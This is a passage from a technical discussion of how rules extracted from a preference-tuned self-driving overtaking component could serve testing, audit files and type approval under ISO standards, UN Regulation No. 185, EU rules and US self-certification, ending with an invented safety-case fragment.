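*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies monitors for models that write out their reasons. The monitors check at run time whether the model's path agrees with those reasons. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guaranteed limits still rely mainly on rule-based software outside the planner.

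The test results apply only to the version of the component tested. After retraining, the developer has to extract the document again and repeat the tests. The developer also has to do this after replacing the path generator or changing the perception software, since either can alter the driving even if the reward model stays the same.

Extraction can give different results even when the component hasn't changed, so the developer should extract the document from the old version twice before comparing it with the new one. If the two documents from the old version differ in three sentences out of 20, three differences after retraining are not evidence of a change in behaviour.

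Repeated testing also makes a pass weaker evidence. A component whose disagreement rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer retrains and tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The file should therefore record every attempt, and each version needs new random scenes. The old scenes are still useful for checking that earlier faults haven't returned.

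### What belongs in the audit file

ISO 26262 already requires evidence on verification planning, change and configuration management, and confidence in tools, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* notes. For a component tuned on preferences, the audit file would also need records of the raters and of how the requirements were extracted. An assessor might start with the recorded disagreements between the document and the component, because a developer who has tested thoroughly will have found some.

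| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Scenes, pairs and choices, with an identifier for each rater; which pairs the extraction used; which hazards no rater saw |
| Raters' instructions | The exact question, the training and any marking scheme |
| Component versions | Reward model, policy, perception software and path generator, including the number of paths it proposes |
| Extraction settings | Method, list of features, size limits, prompts, language model version and random seeds; results of repeated extractions |
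| Requirements | Each sentence marked as a description or a requirement, with a link from each requirement to its hazard |
| Comparisons | Separate results for raters, reward model and policy; results for each hazard; how the developer drew the scenes and how many disagreements the plan allowed |
| Counterfactual tests | What changed in each scene, the predicted effect and the measured effect |
| Disagreements | Every mismatch, its possible harm and cause, and whether the developer changed the component, corrected the document or restricted the operational design domain |
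| Tools | Impact, detection and confidence level for each tool, with any qualification evidence |
| Monitoring | What the fleet records, and which results or updates require a new extraction |
| Sign-off | Who approved the hazard analysis, the document and the test results, for which versions, and when the approval lapses |

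## What do approval authorities accept?

Approval authorities accept a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, together with test results and evidence that the manufacturer manages safety properly. The EU also requires manufacturers to describe how each input affects the car's behaviour, and they could extract part of this description from a learned component. In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale.

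### Standards, laws and two routes to the road

ISO 26262, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Approval depends on the law, which overlaps with these standards. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It distinguishes risks caused by malfunctions from risks that arise without any fault, which is roughly the division between ISO 26262 and SOTIF. It requires a hazard analysis and mentions established techniques such as fault tree analysis, but also allows "any similar process". A developer who has followed the ISO standards will have much of the evidence the authority wants, but the authority still makes its own assessment.

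Under type approval, a government authority assesses a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. A technical service, which is a testing organisation that works on the authority's behalf, often helps with the assessment. Under a UN agreement of 1958, member countries also recognise each other's approvals.

The United States uses self-certification instead. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association of carmakers and suppliers, explains that federal law requires safety standards to be stated in objective, measurable terms so that manufacturers can determine whether their own vehicles comply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the standards and investigates defects. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, notes that this oversight mostly happens once vehicles are on the road.

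In Europe, the developer of the cyclist component would have to convince an authority before selling the first car. In the United States, NHTSA might not see the extracted document until it investigated a crash.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also for countries that don't, including the United States. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both cover systems that let the driver stop watching the road in at least some situations, as well as more automated systems. Driver assistance has separate rules.

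A treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. The global regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each signatory should start a national process to adopt all or part of it, and must notify the World Forum in writing if it finds that it can't. China published its own mandatory standard for automated driving in July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making.

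The UN rules contain few fixed tests. In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the session report). For the cyclist component, this would mean roughly the following:

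- **Safety management:** Auditors check that the company has working processes for finding hazards, handling requirements and controlling changes over the life of the system.
- **Safety case:** The manufacturer sets out claims about the car, arguments for them and evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls this the draft's "center of gravity".
- **Testing:** The evidence has to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. A late amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. If the simulator can't reproduce a hedge, the manufacturer has to disclose that.
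- **Reporting in service:** The manufacturer promptly notifies the authority of critical events, such as serious crashes, and reports periodically on broader trends.

### A competent and careful driver

The general safety requirement in the January 2026 draft, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, is that the system performs "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance objects that the draft defines neither this baseline nor how a manufacturer would demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports, which disagrees with the industry on most other points, makes the same complaint and asks for objective criteria.

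Under a United Kingdom proposal for the guidance document that will accompany the rules, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the benchmark (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). They could use a reference driver or a description of careful behaviour. A developer using a reference driver might simulate a person with a given reaction time and compare the simulated driver's collisions with the car's. The developer might instead write that a careful driver doesn't overtake a cyclist without a clear view of the oncoming lane, and then test whether the car follows that rule.

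Preference data may not provide such a benchmark, because the raters only chose the better of two overtakes, and a careful driver might have made neither. Asking raters "Would a competent and careful driver do this?" about each clip would fit the legal wording better, but the answers would still show only what raters consider careful.

Two other requirements in the draft are absolute. The system's driving "shall not cause collisions", and it "shall comply with traffic rules". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that no driving system can guarantee the first, because some road users are hidden from view and cars need distance to stop. It objects to the second because American traffic laws vary between states and often require judgement. The two requirements can also conflict. If a cyclist swerves and the car can avoid her only by crossing a solid centre line, it has to break one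 of them. The manufacturer therefore needs an order of priority, such as a rulebook. A learned path selector already has one implicit in its weights.

### Requirements and traceability

The draft requires manufacturers to manage safety requirements throughout their supply chain and to structure the safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. It also requires an independent review. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the draft doesn't specify whether the reviewer has to come from outside the company or what qualifications they need.

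Regulation No. 185 itself has traceability gaps that would lead an engineer to send back a company's file. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in the regulation that have no matching provision for assessment, and assessment provisions that match no requirement.

A guidance document should help settle how authorities interpret the rules. The draft of May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), covers how to structure a safety case, how to confirm its claims by testing, and what evidence can show that simulations are credible. It introduces no new obligations. The World Forum may adopt the document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so authorities could have to apply the regulation without it for some weeks.

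The supply chain affects how rules can be extracted, because a carmaker may buy the whole driving system. The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have discussed approving automated driving systems separately from the vehicle, which would avoid repeated assessments for different models. They warn, however, that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A carmaker that buys the system might have neither the raters' choices nor the network's weights. It could still extract a rule set if the supplier let it query the scoring network, because methods such as TREPAN need only inputs and outputs.

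### Artificial intelligence in the UN rules

CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, describes the UN rules as technology-neutral (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026), so they apply to both learned and hand-written path selectors. In 2023, CLEPA and OICA, the international association of carmakers, took the position that existing vehicle regulations were still effective for machine learning as then used in cars (GlobalAutoRegs' *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning*, 2023). A year earlier, France's expert had called transparency the basis for trust in AI and stressed the importance of being able to check that such systems work properly (GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

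The wording on AI was still under negotiation shortly before the drafts were ready. In December 2025, the two associations submitted a proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), to clarify the draft global regulation's statement on the use of AI. In June 2026, they also sought to revise the paragraph on concept drift, where the world changes and a model's training no longer fits it, in a reference document by the UN's informal group on AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

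The disagreement that matters most for extraction is about retraining. According to a paper on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, cars under these regulations don't learn on the road, and retraining creates a new version that the manufacturer has to verify, validate and submit for assessment again. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an audited "AI Management System" to the informal group. It would cover data, model development, testing and changes, so that manufacturers wouldn't need AI test procedures for each product or new approvals for model updates.

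If the developer retrains the cyclist component every month, an assessor using the first approach could compare each new extracted document with the last one and ask why a sentence had changed. Under the Dutch proposal, the assessor would audit the process that produces and checks these documents, but might never read the document for the version on the road. That is workable if the process includes firm limits, such as halting the release when a new sentence about the oncoming lane appears, until a hazard analyst has approved it.

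The US Food and Drug Administration already allows something similar for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device's machine learning, how the manufacturer will test them, and their risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. It is easier to describe a change in advance when the system will be retrained on images from more scanners than when it will learn from preferences that raters have not yet given.

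The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published a concept paper in 2024 with guidance on machine learning. EASA asks developers to write requirements for a learned component and its data, then show that training met them. The paper covers explainability separately. A developer who followed this approach would start from requirements, as in the stop-sign example under ISO/PAS 8800, and would have less need to recover them afterwards.

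Systems that use one network for the whole driving task are harder to assess. In October 2026, Japan told the UN drafting group that it is hard to see how these systems make decisions, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed first identifying the issues, then discussing whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, intermediate proposals for the second phase of the UN rules are due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. The cyclist component avoids some of the problems Japan raised because its scoring network is separate.

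### What the EU wants in writing

The EU already has binding rules, and their documentation requirements are the best available guide to what an authority might do with an extracted document. As adopted in 2022, the regulation covers vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area, on a predefined route between two hubs, or in a car park. (The current consolidated version dates from March 2026.)

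The manufacturer submits a short information document and a formal package that explains the system and its safety concept. A more detailed confidential analysis stays with the manufacturer, who must keep it for ten years after production ends, and the authority can inspect it on site. A decision tree and its test results would fit in this confidential analysis, and the formal package could contain the few sentences that the safety argument relies on.

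The table compares some of the regulation's requirements with what a rule set extracted from the cyclist component could offer.

| Requirement | What the rule set could contribute | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| List every input and describe how it affects behaviour | The effect of gap, speed and oncoming traffic on the choice of path | Inputs that the network uses but the rule set omits |
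| Show how the manufacturer determined the system's decision logic during development | A description of what training produced | Why the developer considered that logic acceptable |
| Analyse hazards from harm to design and from design to harm | Dangerous habits, as a starting point for the second direction | Hazards that nobody can see in the rules |
| Present an argument that is "understandable and logical" | Sentences that an assessor can read and dispute | Whether the sentences are true of the car |
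| Have processes for managing and implementing requirements | Candidates for new requirements | A hazard, a justification and a test for each one |

The first row comes closest to requiring extraction. An engineer can read the effect of each input from the code of a hand-written planner, but has to find it by experiment for a learned one. A tree or a set of counterfactual tests is a reasonable way to do this. However, describing the inputs one at a time could mislead, because a wide gap may be good on a straight road and dangerous before a bend.

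The second row is less favourable. The manufacturer must demonstrate how it "determined the realisation of the ADS [automated driving system] logic" while designing and developing the system. A rule set extracted from a finished network shows the logic that resulted. An authority could accept it together with the training records, or could object that the manufacturer didn't determine the logic and only examined it afterwards. The wording doesn't settle this. A developer would have a better case if it extracted rules from each trial version, changed the training when a rule was dangerous, and recorded those decisions.

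The authority spot-checks the argument, tests selected functions on a track and observes the car in real traffic. The results "shall correspond with the description" the manufacturer provided, so developers have a reason to be careful about what they file. Suppose the description says "The car does not start an overtake while a detected oncoming vehicle is less than 6 seconds away", and in a track test the car pulls out when a detected oncoming vehicle is 5.8 seconds away. The overtake may have been safe, but the description was wrong. An honest developer would mark the sentence as an approximation and report how often the car departs from it, rather than make it too vague for any test to contradict.

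### Limits that don't come from preferences

Some of the regulation's own requirements show how an authority sets a limit without consulting raters. If a cyclist riding in the same direction moves more than 30 centimetres into the car's lane, the car must avoid her, provided that she was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand and the time to collision is long enough. The regulation's table of minimum times for an ordinary car fits the formula

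$$t = \frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.1 + \frac{0.3}{2}$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 m/s² is the car's braking, 0.1 seconds is the delay before braking starts, and 0.3 seconds is the time that the brakes take to reach full force. A car at 50 km/h behind a cyclist at 18 km/h is 32 km/h faster, or 8.9 metres per second. The minimum is then about 0.99 seconds, which means that the car has to avoid her if she moves over at least 8.8 metres ahead of it.

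Every number in this limit has a physical meaning, and an assessor can test the limit regardless of what the car learned. But the limit doesn't determine how much room to leave when passing or whether to overtake before a bend. In the regulation's table of example responses, the entry for a cyclist riding in the lane is "Yield, follow". The regulation also requires scenarios for reasonably foreseeable critical situations beyond those it lists, so a manufacturer whose car also overtakes has to develop its own overtaking scenarios. An extracted rule that favours wide passes regardless of the view ahead would be a good reason to include blind bends in them.

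The regulation also calls for an overall risk target and suggests, as one possibility, at most one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing directly that a system meets this target, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death, so the manufacturer also has to show, scenario by scenario, that the system doesn't increase risk compared with human drivers.

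### Driver assistance and the AI Act

Driver-assistance systems come under UN Regulation No. 171, which relies more on the driver. Some provisions in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, use the phrase "the system shall be designed to". When the system starts a manoeuvre, it must be designed to follow national traffic rules. The regulation accepts that full compliance may not be achievable, because the rules are complex and differ between countries. It treats the driver's continued involvement as compensating for this, and the driver remains responsible.

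A supervised version of the cyclist component could therefore be allowed gaps in its handling of traffic rules that a driverless version could not. But the driver can compensate only for habits she notices in time. If the car usually gives cyclists plenty of room, she may not expect it to do the same before a blind bend. An extracted description would help in writing warnings for the owner's manual and choosing scenes to test whether drivers intervene.

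Most of the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk AI don't apply directly to vehicles, because the Act lists type-approval law among the product laws it treats separately (Annex I, Section B). Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance and technical documentation, into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. This could eventually lead approval authorities to ask more detailed questions about preference data, such as who the raters were and which scenes they never saw, but a manufacturer applying today has to comply with the existing vehicle regulation.

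### The American objections

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports safety cases in principle but opposes a government review before deployment. It argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical infrastructure to conduct one. It also claims that "no jurisdiction" has the capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the draft global regulation envisages. The industry has an interest in this conclusion, but the concern is reasonable, because a safety case for a learned component might include millions of simulated scenes and several networks, more than a few officials can re-examine.

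Consumer Reports draws the opposite conclusion from the same system. It warns that without independent assessment, safety cases would risk becoming "unreviewed self-attestations". It suggests that NHTSA either evaluate the claims itself or require independent experts to do so. It also wants companies to report how many miles their systems drive, because crash counts mean little without mileage.

The risk of lawsuits in the United States discourages companies from extracting their cars' learned behaviour. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation worries that safety cases and internal records would become evidence in lawsuits, and asks for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions. A file containing the sentence "The car moves fully into the oncoming lane, regardless of visibility" would help lawyers for anyone hurt in a head-on crash, while a company that never extracted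 its car's habits would have no such sentence to hand over. Legal protection for findings that a company promptly investigated and corrected would reduce this problem without protecting companies that ignored their findings.

Binding federal rules on safety cases don't appear close. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, may add a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency spent the first half of 2026 trying to ease regulation of manufacturers, including by requesting comments on "vestigial" safety standards.

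### Is a readable document necessary?

Approval based on outcomes arguably makes extraction less necessary. A driving examiner watches a learner drive and doesn't ask her for a written account of how she weighs a cyclist against an oncoming car. Authorities can likewise measure a car's behaviour without reading its network. The European Commission's researchers tested simple safety indicators on recorded human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with 0.832, where guessing would give 0.5. Neither indicator requires any knowledge of how the driver makes decisions.

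However, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that extensive documentation can freeze specifications and slow improvements. If a developer delays a safer version for two months to update a rule set, people may be hurt in the meantime.

But a driving test relies on people being similar. An examiner who sees a learner handle twenty junctions well can assume that she won't drive into the oncoming lane before a bend, because she understands what might be behind it. Nobody can assume the same about a network tuned on clips without bends. Serious accidents are also too rare for the authority to judge the car by its outcomes before approval. The authority can test only a small number of scenes, so it needs some idea of where the car might go wrong in order to choose them. After an accident, investigators need to find out whether the car did something unusual or behaved as every other car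 in the fleet would.

So assessors need something readable to challenge, but most of it doesn't have to come from extraction. PS-12, with its hazard and its derivation of 1.5 metres, is readable and testable whether or not anyone has looked inside the path selector. Extraction adds information about behaviour for which nobody wrote a requirement. It is most useful in an approval for helping the authority choose its spot checks. If the technical service has time for 40 track runs, a list of the car's learned habits could show which ten are most likely to reveal a problem.

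### A fragment of a safety case

An extracted rule set can support a claim about the hazard analysis more easily than a claim that the car is safe. In this invented fragment, it supports claim C-4:

Claim C-4 is that the hazard analysis takes account of the path selector's learned preferences in overtakes of cyclists. To support it, the developer extracted a rule set from the scoring network, compared it with the driving of release 3.2, and gave the hazard analysts every rule that could favour a dangerous path. The evidence consists of the rule set, with the extraction settings and the results of a second extraction (E-1); a comparison in 3,000 randomly drawn overtakes, which found no disagreements (E-2); and the analysts' record for each rule (E-3). One rule ranks wide passes highest whatever the view ahead, which led the analysts to identify hazard H-12, a head-on collision before a blind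 bend. E-2 contains only about three blind bends, so the developer still needs comparisons in scenes drawn for each serious hazard. It also needs counterfactual tests of whether the car responds to the features named in the rules, and a hazard analysis by people who haven't seen the rule set, to find what the rules omit. After any retraining or change to the path generator, the developer needs to repeat the extraction and comparison.

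An assessor could dispute several parts of the fragment. She could ask how the developer sampled the 3,000 overtakes, or pick one rule and have the technical service try to contradict it on a track. She could also ask what happened after the analysts recorded H-12, because C-4 would remain true even if the developer did nothing about the hazard.

The safety of the overtake itself needs a separate claim, for example:

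> **C-5.** The car does not enter the oncoming lane to overtake unless its sensors confirm that the lane is clear for the whole distance of the overtake.

This claim should rest on the requirement derived from H-12, simulated tests of the released car approaching thousands of bends, track tests, and evidence that the checker beside the planner works. Its evidence shouldn't include E-1. If the assessor then finds that the rule set is inaccurate, C-4 fails and the analysts have to look for hazards again, but the tests behind C-5 are still valid.
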